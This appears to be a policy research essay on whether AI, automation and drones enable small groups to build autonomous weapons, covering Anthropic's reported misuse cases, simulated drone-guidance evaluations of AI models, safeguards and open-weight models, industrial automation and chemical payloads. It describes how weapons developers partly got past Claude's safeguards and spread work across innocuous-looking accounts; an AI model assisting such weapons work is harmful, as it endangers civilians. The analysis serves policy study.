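| Yemen | A weapons engineering cell in the north | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | A test firing that appears to have failed |
| Russia | A small freelance team | Software for an autonomous attack swarm | Simulation, with code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| China | Someone associated with a defence manufacturer | A specification and proposal for an anti-torpedo system | Documents and pieces of software |
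| China | A military-industrial researcher | Software for planning attacks on radars and air defences | Twelve versions, the later work using targets in Taiwan |
| Russia | A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Buying goods with both civilian and military uses | Tender documents and requests to suppliers |
| China | A defence intelligence writer with a team of three | Gathering public information on microwave weapons | Briefings for senior officials |

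Only one of the six projects was about drone swarms, and none involved the kind of terrorist cell the sceptics have in mind. Volz writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the context makes clear the Yemeni case refers to the Houthis. The Houthis hold territory and have a state sponsor. In all four projects that developed weapons, Anthropic found that the people involved already had access to the hardware and expertise in it.

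The Yemeni cell still shows what AI can do for a group with few programmers. Its members used Claude in place of human software engineers and ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all. When the test firing went wrong, they asked Claude why within hours. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon.

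Replacing engineers with software also meant that fewer people might inform on the cell. But using Claude exposed part of the cell's work to an American company, which closed the cell's accounts and shared what it had learned.

Six cases are weak evidence of how common such projects are. Anthropic chose them as the most notable, and it can only describe what it noticed. Outsiders cannot check the account because the conversations are private.

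### The Russian freelancers

The swarm project comes closest to the fear that a few people could build autonomous weapons by themselves. Anthropic believes the developers were a small, specialised team of freelancers who did both civilian and military work and were not part of the Russian state. They had ties to a regional university with a research centre associated with the Russian Academy of Sciences. They began in mid-May 2026 and called the project "DronDoc" or "Serafim".

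The team wanted a swarm of one-way attack drones that would coordinate with one another, choose targets and detonate without a person's approval. The software's possible targets included people. Claude wrote and tested code for the central parts of the system. The team also trained image-recognition software on combat footage from Ukraine to separate "enemy" from "friendly" targets, counting Russian equipment as friendly. They were therefore attempting ordinary combat, which is harder than indiscriminate attack because a drone has to spare its own side.

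It is uncertain how close the freelancers came. They ran the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, which is well short of flying a swarm. They said they had money from the Russian defence ministry, the National Technology Initiative and the Advanced Research Foundation. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes the foundation as a state body sometimes compared to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Anthropic could not verify any of the funding claims. If they are true, this was a state programme that had hired outsiders; otherwise, a handful of people got this far on their own.

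Anthropic found the project while investigating suspected weapons work and banned the accounts it could link to the team. The team lost access to Claude but kept the code, which Claude had been saving directly into the freelancers' own files. Bans may not keep users out for long either. In a biology case described in the same publication, a banned operator was using Claude again within days.

The team used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work, so an investigator who checked one at random would probably have found nothing about weapons. The team members would not have looked suspicious much of the time either, because they really were freelance programmers with civilian customers. The procurement case was also hard to spot because each request, such as one for a price or a list of suppliers, seemed mundane on its own, according to Anthropic.

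### Drones in simulation

The threat report shows that people tried to use AI for weapons, but not how well the AI performed. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (Anthropic, 2026) tested this separately. In the main drone test, each model had to write software to steer a small simulated drone into a vehicle. The drone started in the air, with the vehicle already marked on its first camera image, so the test covered terminal guidance but not target selection.

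The models worked alone, with a written brief and basic programming tools but no internet access. Each trial gave a model 12 launches. After each launch, the model received the sort of data an engineer would collect from a test flight and could revise its code. Anthropic ran five trials in each of nine settings, or 540 launches per model. The settings varied how the vehicle moved, how visible it was and what surrounded it. Small random changes to each launch prevented the models from memorising a single scene.

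| Model | Hits on a parked, conspicuous vehicle | Hits across all nine settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0.7% |

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own computers.

The easiest setting accounted for nearly half of Opus 5's hits and almost all of Kimi K3's. None of the models consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. The percentages count a model's early failures along with its later, better attempts, so they don't measure the accuracy of a finished product.

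Kimi K3 did much better on an easier task, releasing a simulated load over a stationary, marked target. It succeeded on 83 percent of flights, and Opus 5 succeeded on almost all. With a moving target and gusting wind, Opus 5 succeeded on 28 percent of flights and Kimi K3 on almost none. In a third test, which disrupted the drone's satellite navigation, Kimi K3 ended far from its destination every time the signal was unreliable. The best closed models therefore have a large lead only on hard tasks, so an actor with modest aims would lose little by using the free model.

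These models are no longer the newest. Anthropic now offers Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, and Moonshot has followed K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is also open-weight. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were not in the tests either. The September figures show how the tested models compared at the time, and newer ones may well score higher.

Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview on work that intelligence analysts do, such as judging where someone took a photograph. Its typical error was 37 kilometres, compared with 151 for the best players of a similar online game, though the players saw different images. That is too imprecise for aiming a weapon, but it would narrow a search. Such help matters most to the attackers Kallenborn and colleagues worry about, who have a list of particular people to kill.

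### A floor for software

Anthropic calls its results "a floor rather than a ceiling". A real user could search the internet, reuse existing code, fly a real drone and notice mistakes the model missed. A person could have helped correct many of the weaker models' errors.

That argument is good for software but doesn't carry over to weapons. The simulated camera images were much simpler than real ones, and no motor failed, so a group whose software works in simulation could still be unable to get 50 drones off the ground together. Anthropic itself says that nothing substitutes for testing in hardware, and that access to materials and manufacturing equipment remains an important constraint for now.

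The tests also did not measure uplift, as Anthropic acknowledges. Measuring it would require comparing similar people with and without AI, perhaps on a harmless task such as getting several drones to survey a field. Opus 5 can write guidance code, but we can't infer from that how much it helps a trained engineer, who could have written the code anyway, or whether a novice could do anything with the result.

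In *Robot builds a robot's brain*, Burke (2025) had an AI model write all the code for a drone control system, with very little human input, and then used the system to fly a real drone. This shows that AI-written code can work on real hardware, though Burke was an academic who knew what a working system should look like.

Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* set a harder task, in which a model had to make a drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs, which builds tests of AI systems, divided the task into five parts and tested 15 models on software versions of each. Its own staff had solved every part using AI coding tools. Claude Fable 5, the best model, matched or beat the staff on four parts but failed to build an accurate map of the rooms. On the real drone, this failure undermined its work on the other parts, because the drone flew at a wall that the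 software had misidentified as a doorway.

Anthropic and Andon Labs also found that Fable 5 could match the staff on four parts in its best run but on only three on average. Average performance trailed the best by about six months. Occasional success would be enough for a demonstration, but an attack with many drones needs most of them to work on the same day, with no second attempt.

The only novice in this evidence is the reporter Matt Smith, who had no engineering background. For the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (2026), Smith spent months trying to build an autonomous drone, without explosives, using advice from popular chatbots. The chatbots were willing to help, and the programming went quickly once Smith got to it, but building the aircraft was slow. The chatbots were bad at identifying problems such as a wire Smith had connected in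 the wrong place. Smith eventually hired several people with drone experience. In July 2026 the drone finally flew a route by itself, then crashed.

One failed attempt proves very little, and a more patient or talented beginner might have succeeded. Smith thinks the outcome could be different within a few years. But the failure fits the other evidence, because AI helped most with code and least with work that required someone to see and touch the machine. The attempt also involved only one drone, and Smith could hire strangers openly and test in a field, which a terrorist cell could not safely do.

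In the earlier invented example, a plan with five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, had about a 3 percent chance of succeeding overall. If AI made the coordination software certain to work and changed nothing else, the overall chance would only double, to about 6 percent. AI can also help with buying things, as the Moscow procurement manager found. If it also raised the chance of obtaining the machines from 50 to 70 percent, the overall chance would reach almost 9 percent.

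People can also steal expertise. In one espionage case that Anthropic describes, a Russian group that used AI throughout its hacking stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, along with the emails of at least two makers of drone components. The group appears to have been linked to the Russian state, but similar tools are spreading among criminals. A small group that could steal or buy a tested system would not need to rely on new code.

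### What developers can block

Anthropic forbids its customers to design or develop weapons with Claude. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), announced in October, draws partly on misuse the company had found and adds controls for when Claude takes physical actions autonomously. According to InternetUA's *Anthropic заборонила ображати Claude* (2026), the weapons ban now expressly covers the software and components that make a weapon work, as well as the arming of drones and other autonomous vehicles.

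Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also states that the company enforces its rules by monitoring use and blocking some outputs as they are produced, and that it can restrict or close accounts. Anthropic has recently added automatic filters, called classifiers, for requests about weapons development and powerful explosives. It expects them to be imperfect because the engineering has both civilian and military uses. For example, the same software that keeps a moving car in view for a film crew or a rescue team could be used in a weapon.

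The policy does not exclude whole industries, so a drone company can be a legitimate customer. If few drone customers are building weapons, even an accurate filter will flag mostly innocent ones, and the same problem makes accurate targeting software dangerous in a city. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 customers work on drone software and 20 of them are building weapons. A filter that catches 95 percent of the weapon builders and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will flag 19 weapon builders and about 1,000 innocent customers. Investigators could perhaps review a thousand accounts once, but not every day, and if the filter simply blocked those accounts, the innocent customers would soon go elsewhere.

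Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Volz that suspicious biologists do not declare that they want to kill everybody, and the same is surely true of people who build weapons. Anthropic adds, also about biology, that openly stated malice often points to an unsophisticated actor. If so, safeguards should work best against clumsy novices, who need the most help, and worst against people like the Russian freelancers, who needed less help and had real civilian customers.

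Developers have put much more effort into guarding against other dangers than into guarding against conventional weapons. Anthropic's formal risk thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, and a second framework adds nuclear, radiological and cyber threats, among others. Neither includes conventional weapons. These priorities are defensible, since an engineered disease could kill far more people than any drone attack seen so far, but they leave conventional weapons with newer and less tested safeguards. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that when outside testers asked several recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro, to pick out people and targets in aerial images, no filter blocked a request and the models seldom refused. The testers did not establish whether the models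 would be effective in a real weapon.

### Models that anyone can download

Nearly all of these safeguards depend on the model running on the developer's computers. Moonshot can close an account on its own service, but it cannot monitor how someone uses a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, filter that copy's answers or take it back. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but anyone who has the parameters can change them. Releasing a safer version later does not alter the copies people already have.

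Some of the people Anthropic caught already had alternatives to Claude. The Chinese researcher who planned attacks on air defences had connected the software to a model running on an internal network. The Yemeni cell had built simulation tools that did not depend on Claude. If such people are banned, they may therefore lose only the advantage Claude has over the next best model they can get.

In the simulated tests that difference was large for hard tasks, so safeguards on the best closed models do offer some protection. They delay access to help with the hardest work until open-weight models catch up. Anthropic expects that to happen eventually and warns against mistaking the gap for safety. It sells closed models that compete with free ones, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger of open weights. But it also reported that the main open-weight model it tested did poorly at the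 hardest drone tasks, a result that does not serve that interest.

A company that runs a closed model may also notice weapons work and report it. A group that used a downloaded open-weight model would avoid that risk, though neighbours, sellers and police could still notice the drones.

Anthropic accepts that open-weight models have many benefits, but wants more research into safeguards that still work after someone downloads a model. One option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. This may be practical for a rare pathogen, which relatively few people need to know about. It is much harder for drones, because the same mathematics steers a weapon toward a vehicle and keeps a delivery drone on course.

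## Whether mines and factories can supply such weapons without people

Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, but every drone needs metal, motors, a battery and a person or machine to assemble it. Machines now do a lot of the work of turning ore into weapons, mostly repetitive tasks in purpose-built sites. People do the rest, and production would soon stop without them.

### Driverless trucks

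Haulage is the most visible success of mining automation. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) lists 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines worldwide as of July 2026, including some that could run without drivers but do not yet do so. A year earlier, the trade site Mining Technology, using the same firm's data, expected the total to approach 5,000 by the end of 2030, but the total passed that figure more than four years early.

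| | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 562 | 2,090 | 3,843 |
| Rest of the world | 1,518 | 1,742 | 1,841 |
| Total | 2,080 | 3,832 | 5,684 |

Almost all the recent growth has been in China. The rest of the world added 99 trucks in the latest year, an increase of about 6 percent. China's own figures are higher still, with Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reporting more than 4,000 trucks at the end of 2025. In *Autonomous electric trucks drive China's shift to smart, green mining*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues quote a coal association official who gives a similar total for open-pit coal mines alone, up from 88 vehicles in 2020. The counts probably cover slightly different vehicles.

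In July 2025, China Energy had 509 of these trucks and Guanghui Energy had 420, apparently all at one coal mine. BHP had 360 and Rio Tinto 305, according to Mining Technology. By July 2026, Guanghui had the largest fleet, and Yankuang, another Chinese coal company, had overtaken both BHP and Rio Tinto. These totals are approximate too, since the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* had already reported more than 360 at Rio Tinto's iron ore mines in the Pilbara region of Western Australia.

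Some Australian mines have almost no truck drivers left. Evans reports in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* that more than 90 percent of Rio Tinto's Pilbara trucks are autonomous, as are all 41 at BHP's South Flank mine and all 78 at Roy Hill. The Roy Hill trucks have moved over 500 million tonnes of material, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

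Other mining machines are well behind trucks in automation. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Surface Blasthole Drills in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) finds only 426 autonomous drills worldwide, 166 of them in Australia. China is not among the top four countries for these drills, so its lead in automation is much narrower than the truck count suggests. Mining Technology has reported that 4.2 percent of trucks, drills and underground loaders are autonomous, ready for autonomous operation or remotely controlled.

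These trucks also mostly carry the wrong materials for a drone factory. The Chinese ones mainly haul coal and those in the Pilbara haul iron ore, while a drone needs copper, lithium and the rare earth metals in its magnets. Chile, the largest copper producer, had 208 autonomous trucks in July 2025. The same software would work in a copper pit, so the gap is due more to investment than to technology. But any ore must still go through smelters or chemical plants, which have their own control rooms and repair crews.

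### Four hundred people at a driverless mine

When the BBC visited Rio Tinto's Greater Nammuldi mine, the site had more than 50 driverless trucks but still had about 400 workers present at any one time. Controllers in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, each watched about 25 trucks. At that ratio, 15 people on shift could supervise the company's whole Pilbara fleet.

Removing the drivers removes only part of the workforce. People at Rio Tinto's mines still operated the excavators, loaders and bulldozers, although Komatsu and Caterpillar were working on versions without operators. Evans explains that haulage is easier to automate than maintenance because trucks repeat the same routes in a controlled area, while maintenance is less predictable. A mechanic may have to find out why a pump has failed, reach it and free a rusted bolt.

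Blasting also still needs people, because crews must load explosives into the drill holes. ABB's *Automated robot charger pilot solution for remote blasting of rock face* calls this one of the few manual processes left in mining. ABB sells a robot for the job, however, and the 400 workers at Greater Nammuldi suggest that more than a few manual processes remain. As of August 2026, the explosives company Orica was still planning customer trials of automated and remotely operated equipment, according to its *Surface Mining Automation Program* (2026).

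Geologists and engineers decide where to dig, with more help from software than before. Xinhua reports that a Chinese AI mapping system identifies rock bodies with over 90 percent accuracy and makes mapping more than 50 percent more efficient. People still draw up the mine plan and decide what to do when the ground differs from what they expected.

Driverless machines also still need human help. The BBC's reporter saw trucks stop because the road was rough, and other trucks have lost their grip on wet roads. In one serious accident, an autonomous train ran into a broken-down train that workers were repairing. Li Binghao, who leads a mining technology laboratory at the University of New South Wales, told Evans that underground mines would probably remain only partly autonomous for the foreseeable future.

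China's 1,066 "intelligent" coal mines, which account for more than 65 percent of its coal capacity, also still have human workers. A government plan from August 2026 calls for robots to take over hazardous posts at disaster-prone mines (Zhang, 2026, *China to accelerate AI, robot use in high-risk coal mines*), so people evidently still hold those posts.

Automation changes who could stop a mine by refusing to work. Hundreds of striking drivers were once a serious obstacle, but an owner could replace or threaten 15 controllers much more easily. Mines now depend more on their mechanics, however.

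### Factories with the lights off

The Japanese robot maker FANUC owns the most famous factory without people. In IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025), the AI researcher Toby Walsh writes that robots there have assembled other robots since 2001 with no lights, heating or human supervision.

FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* gives a more modest account. It describes machining plants that can cut robot parts unmanned for long hours, including nights and weekends. Robots also carry out every step in making servo amplifiers, the electronics that drive motors, up to the final tests. But workers and robots together assemble the heavy parts of FANUC's moulding machines and work on the spindles for its machine tools. Even the machining plants probably need people to return after an unmanned run to restock materials and make repairs.

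Getting even that far took a long time. FANUC opened its sheet metal plant in 2000 as its first attempt at full automation, and robots there cut, bend, weld and paint cabinets for robot controllers. According to FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*, small stoppages and inefficient handling of parts held back the first building. The company added a second in 2011 and a third in 2016, with better robot vision and more inspection, and from 2022 ran a renewed version of the first, with 40 percent more capacity than the third. Yet after 22 years of automating cabinet production, one of the world's largest robot makers still aimed to run the plant "for long hours with minimal staff", not with no staff at all.

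A cabinet's design also changes little from year to year, while small military drones change constantly as the other side adapts. A production line that takes years to perfect would suit motors or circuit boards better than whole drones.

Humanoid robots might shorten that work, because a machine with good hands could take over odd jobs without a new production line. At the growth rate Denain and Rivière found, companies would make about 64,000 of them in 2026, a tiny number compared with the world's factory workers. To run a factory without people, humanoids would have to maintain the plant and one another for months, and no company appears to have shown that they can.

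### Millions of drones, made largely by hand

A country can build millions of drones a year without autonomous mines or factories, as Ukraine has done. It made about 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025 (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*, 2026). The 2025 total included about 3 million FPV drones for the army, according to the defence minister's figure (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*, 2025). Ukraine wants to build more than 7 million drones in 2026 (Wall, *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*, 2026).

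| Country | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | At least 4 million | More than 7 million planned | Military drones of all kinds |
| Russia | About 4 million | 7.3 million planned | FPV drones only, from Ukrainian estimates |
| China | About 2 million a year | No separate figure | Mostly simple civilian drones |
| United States | About 100,000 a year | No separate figure | Combat drones |

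The Russian row is the least reliable. Ukraine's top commander gave the 2026 figure in Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns* (2026). The 2025 figure of about 4 million is calculated by subtracting the 3 million increase that Ukraine's General Staff described to RBC-Ukraine (2026). But TechRadar, which also gives the Chinese estimate, cites Ukrainian intelligence assessments of only 1.2 to 1.8 million Russian drones a year. The two estimates can't both be right for 2025, because the lower one covers all drones and the higher one only FPV drones. Ukraine also has a reason to stress the higher number when it asks its allies for help.

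Claims about capacity can also overstate what factories actually make. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) says the country could make over 8 million FPV drones a year, and President Zelensky has since spoken of 10 million drones. TechRadar puts likely output in 2026 at 5 or 6 million. The Polish think tank OSW (2025) found that a Ukrainian brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month but needed about 2,500, so factories with spare capacity are probably short of money or parts.

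FPV drone production rose from between 3,000 and 5,000 in 2022 to about 3 million in 2025, according to Just Security. Output from this human-run industry therefore doubled nine or ten times in three years, slightly faster than in the most optimistic of Binder's automated economies. The industry could grow so quickly because it started tiny and drew workers and parts from a huge world economy, which an economy that had to make all its own inputs could not do.

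More than 160 companies make FPV drones in Ukraine, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026). Machines place components on circuit boards and cut the frames, but workers do much of the final assembly by hand. They solder wires, screw motors to frames and test the finished drones. Official totals don't separate hand-built drones from the rest, so any exact figure for their share would be a guess.

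Automating those benches would replace relatively few workers. If a drone took three hours to assemble (an invented figure), four million drones would take 12 million hours, which is a year's work for fewer than 7,000 people. A country at war can find that many, so needing fewer workers would matter more to a ruler or a company trying to keep an arsenal secret.

### Parts from China

Ukraine and Russia both depend on Chinese drone parts. Most FPV drones have four motors, so 3 million drones need about 12 million motors, and China makes nearly all the permanent magnets in those motors. It also makes most of the world's lithium-ion battery cells and many of the cheap cameras, radios and control boards in small drones. Ukrainian companies have begun to make more of these parts, but a motor wound in Ukraine may still contain Chinese magnets.

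The simple chips that keep a drone level come from several countries and are easy to replace, but the more powerful computers that recognise targets are harder to replace. Nvidia, which made the computers in two of the Russian drones from Zaporizhzhia, relies heavily on factories in Taiwan. China makes nearly everything else in a drone but still trails in the most advanced chips.

No country makes the whole machine alone, and counting the workers in one assembly hall misses the work done by suppliers. As an invented example, suppose a drone takes three hours of work in final assembly and seven hours at the companies that supply its parts, metal, power and transport. Robots that did all the assembly would cut the total from ten hours to seven. Getting to zero would also mean replacing the crew at the magnet furnace, the technicians in the chip plant and the mechanics at the mine.

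### Seizing a resource and using it

An attacker can cut off a resource without being able to run the facilities that supply it. A drone attack cut Saudi oil output in 2019, and drone strikes blacked out much of Sudan in late 2026. Drones have also made places nearly unlivable. In and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, Russian pilots have used small drones to hunt civilians on foot, in cars and in ambulances, which a UN commission of inquiry described in 2025 as a crime against humanity. The pilots chose their victims through a camera, so these attacks did not require autonomy.

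A single strike on a power station usually causes only a temporary shortage, because repair crews can fix the damage. Causing mass harm through such shortages requires a sustained campaign, and human workers can already mass-produce enough weapons to supply one.

Taking ground with machines alone is much rarer. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered a position to its aerial drones and ground robots, without infantry in the assault. This is the brigade's own account, and a trench is much smaller than a mine or a port. Still, Ukraine's General Staff told RBC-Ukraine that it was replacing soldiers with ground robots and that production had reached tens of thousands a year. Robots that could hold a trench might one day guard a reservoir or a refinery with very few soldiers supporting them.

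Those who seize a resource today still need people to make it useful. Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022 and depended on its Ukrainian staff to keep it safe. The reactors stopped supplying electricity that September. In eastern Congo, the rebel group M23 took the Rubaya mines in 2024 and has profited by taxing the coltan that diggers extract with hand tools. (Coltan is the ore of tantalum, a metal used in electronics.)

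Rubaya is in some ways more useful to an armed group than a modern automated mine. People who dig by hand can keep working after a new group takes control, but driverless trucks need a control system, precise satellite positioning, spare parts and usually the manufacturer's help. In 2022 Russian soldiers took farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol and shipped some of it to Chechnya, where it would not start because someone had locked it remotely.

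### Control from a distance

Whoever controls the lock that frustrated the thieves in Melitopol could also use it to disable machines that their owners still have. Rio Tinto's centre in Perth directs trucks, drills and trains for 17 mines, as well as plant and port functions. This saves labour, but an intruder in the centre's systems might disrupt all of these operations.

Attackers have already reached comparable systems. In December 2015 hackers took over operators' computers at Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to roughly 225,000 customers. Staff restored it within hours, partly by going to substations and working the switches by hand. In 2019 ransomware forced the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro to run some plants manually. In both cases the companies recovered because they still had workers who could run the equipment without the software. A mine or power grid without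 such workers would be down for longer.

Such machines are much easier to stop than to take over and use. Rio Tinto's trucks follow set courses and halt when their sensors detect an obstacle, and the vehicles in the autonomous zone have emergency buttons that can stop the system. Designers added these features to prevent accidents, not to resist a skilled intruder, but the features give people on site a chance to intervene. That chance shrinks as supervisors come to trust the machines. Sharon Parker, who studies technology and work, warned in Evans's article that people overseeing automated systems can become complacent and fail to notice when things go wrong.

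Suppliers may be a bigger weakness than any single control room. Six manufacturers account for over 90 percent of the autonomous trucks whose brand GlobalData has identified. A bad software update from one of them, caused by a mistake, a hostile government or an AI system that wrote the code, could reach mines in several countries at once. It would probably cause a shortage of mined materials rather than many deaths, since few people live near haul roads. The same weakness in water or electricity systems would be far more dangerous, although no known cyberattack on industrial machines has caused mass deaths.

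### Signs of a machine economy

A self-sustaining machine economy would keep producing goods and replacing its own equipment after the workers had left. More trucks or drones would be poor evidence of such an economy, because both can grow in number while thousands of people still make their parts and repair them, as has happened with drones in Ukraine.

The number of workers needed for maintenance would be much better evidence. Walsh reports that automation cut the usual crew at an oil well from 20 people to five. If the workforce at a mine like Greater Nammuldi fell from 400 to 40 with no loss of output, and the company had not simply moved the repairs to a contractor's workshop, automation would have taken over much of the maintenance, which is the hard part. For factories, the comparable measure is how long a plant runs before someone has to go in. FANUC's machining plants can run unattended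 through nights and weekends. Running for several months, including a change of product, would be much stronger evidence that a factory can operate without people.

Most robots today make goods for people. If a growing share went to mines, power stations and parts factories that supply robot makers, that would suggest robot production was becoming self-sustaining. So would a company or state taking control of its own supply of magnets, bearings, motors and chips even where imports were cheaper. Governments also do this because they fear a blockade, so it would be a reason to look more closely, not proof.

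Inspectors could partly measure how much production still depends on people if companies had to report the hours people work at each stage, including at their suppliers. Without such reports, the best evidence might come from a long strike or an epidemic that kept workers at home. If the mines, smelters and factories of one supply chain kept producing robots and spare parts for months without their staff, that would show the supply chain no longer needed them.

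## Whether toxic payloads add to the danger

Nearly all drones that armies and armed groups use to kill people carry explosives, which harm only those nearby. A toxic payload might let the same number of drones harm more people. Specialists in chemical and biological weapons raised that possibility well before Ukraine and Russia began building drones by the million.

Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek, who teaches nonproliferation at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, examined swarms and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Swarming Destruction* (2018). In a shorter version, *Drones of Mass Destruction*, published by War on the Rocks, they argue that swarms strongly favour the attacker when used with chemical and biological weapons. Armies have found these weapons unreliable, and protective gear can defeat them, but Kallenborn and Bleek expect drones that share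 information to make the weapons more reliable and easier to aim.

Kallenborn and Bleek also worry that drones could weaken the taboo against chemical and biological weapons by making their use more precise. In 1968, nerve agent drifted from an army test site in Utah onto farmland and killed thousands of sheep, and the outcry helped end the American biological weapons programme. A government that believed it could use such weapons on soldiers and spare a nearby village would have one less reason to renounce them. Kallenborn and Bleek present this as a possibility, since law and public opinion might still restrain governments.

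This is in tension with Kallenborn's later case for the WMD label, which depends partly on swarms being unable to tell civilians from soldiers. Both can be true, because a swarm can aim precisely at the wrong person. But a toxic weapon that goes exactly where faulty software sends it still harms civilians, so the supposed moral advantage of precision may exist mostly in the minds of the people ordering its use, though their belief in it could be enough to weaken the taboo against toxic weapons.

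Swarms could help defenders too. They could look for hidden stockpiles after a war, search borders for smuggled material, check one another's readings to reduce false alarms, and map contaminated areas so that rescuers know where to go. Some might even help clean up. Kallenborn and Bleek think these benefits matter less than the help to attackers, because chemical and biological attacks are rare and reliable detectors for drones might be hard to build. The point about rarity is odd, since it makes the help to attackers matter less too.

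They take a different view of nuclear weapons. A warhead already does so much damage that delivering it better would change little. But a swarm that helped find a country's missile submarines could make its government doubt that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack, and the government might then build more of them or take greater risks in a crisis. Swarms might therefore contribute to the most deaths by helping to cause a nuclear war, even if no drone carried anything toxic.

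### Getting an agent and using it

The argument about chemical and biological weapons assumes that the attacker already has one. Sceptics reply that very few groups obtain such weapons, so most never reach the point where drones would help. CSIS takes roughly this view of biological weapons.

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained chemists and its own chemical plant, and it made a nerve agent. It also acquired remote-controlled helicopters for use in attacks, but they reportedly crashed in trials, and in Tokyo in 1995 its members released the agent themselves. Modern drones are much easier to fly, so a similar cult might now succeed with the aircraft. It would still face serious difficulties in producing the agent, as Aum did with a plant that never worked as planned.

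The Islamic State had chemical weapons and drones at the same time. It mounted hundreds of drone attacks in a single month. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) held it responsible for a 2015 chemical attack on the Syrian town of Marea. Kallenborn and Bleek report that the group was interested in combining the two, but there is no well-documented case in which it killed people that way. Perhaps the combination was too hard, or perhaps explosives worked well enough that the group had little reason to persist.

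The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Sceptics name two obstacles, acquiring an agent and using it effectively, and Kallenborn and Bleek claim only that swarms would lower the second. But a coordinated swarm is hard to make, so the groups that most need help with delivery are the least able to build one. A state could acquire an agent and build a swarm, but it already has aircraft and missiles that can deliver the agent. In 1988 Iraqi aircraft killed several thousand people with chemical weapons in the Kurdish town of Halabja. Drones matter even less for a contagious disease, because infected people spread it.

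A breakthrough in making agents, perhaps with help from AI, would therefore increase the danger from terrorists more than a better drone would.

### What the Chemical Weapons Convention bans

Chemical agents are hard to get partly because of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Its members may not develop, make, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else to do so. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone intends to harm people with it outside the purposes the treaty allows, even if it is a new compound that is not on any list. The ban also covers equipment designed specifically for chemical weapons, which would include a drone built for that purpose but not an ordinary drone sold in a shop.

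The treaty classes tear gas as a riot-control agent, which it defines as an unlisted chemical that quickly irritates or disables people, with effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. Police may use it, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare, and OPCW (2025) states that it counts as a chemical weapon if they do. One common justification for banning tear gas in war, even though armies may lawfully shoot enemy soldiers, is that soldiers under attack cannot tell it from a more harmful chemical and may respond with one.

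The OPCW checks compliance by comparing what governments declare with what its inspectors find at military sites and chemical plants. In 2023 it confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpiles, which had totalled 72,304 tonnes across its 193 member states. Inspectors have more difficulty checking what a government leaves out of its declaration. Any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but no member used this power in the treaty's first 25 years.

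Only governments are parties to the treaty, so each has to make the banned acts crimes under its own law for the ban to apply to terrorists. Japan had no law specifically against making nerve agents until after the Tokyo attack.

According to Arms Control Today, the OPCW can formally investigate an alleged attack only after a "specific substantiated request" from at least one member state. A member can also ask for a technical assistance visit, in which experts assess samples and other evidence, and Ukraine chose to request such visits instead.

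### Tear gas in the trenches

Ukraine first accused Russia of using chemical weapons in September 2022. In May 2023 a Russian battalion commander claimed to have dropped grenades containing chemical agents on Ukrainian soldiers, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*. A year later the OPCW still considered the information from both countries "insufficiently substantiated", according to the Kyiv Independent's *OPCW both Russian and Ukrainian chemical weapons claims insufficiently substantiated*.

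Three OPCW reports between November 2024 and June 2025 then confirmed that a riot-control agent was present at the front in the Dnipropetrovsk region. The third, OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), links the agent to a drone most clearly. On February 28, 2025, a Ukrainian border guard near the village of Mariivka picked up the video feed of an approaching FPV drone and recognised the power lines near his dugout. The head of the post ran out and shot at the drone. After it came down and caught fire, the guards found two grenades beside it. Two laboratories separately identified the agent or related chemicals in both grenades, in the soil and plants around them and, at very low levels, on the drone's frame.

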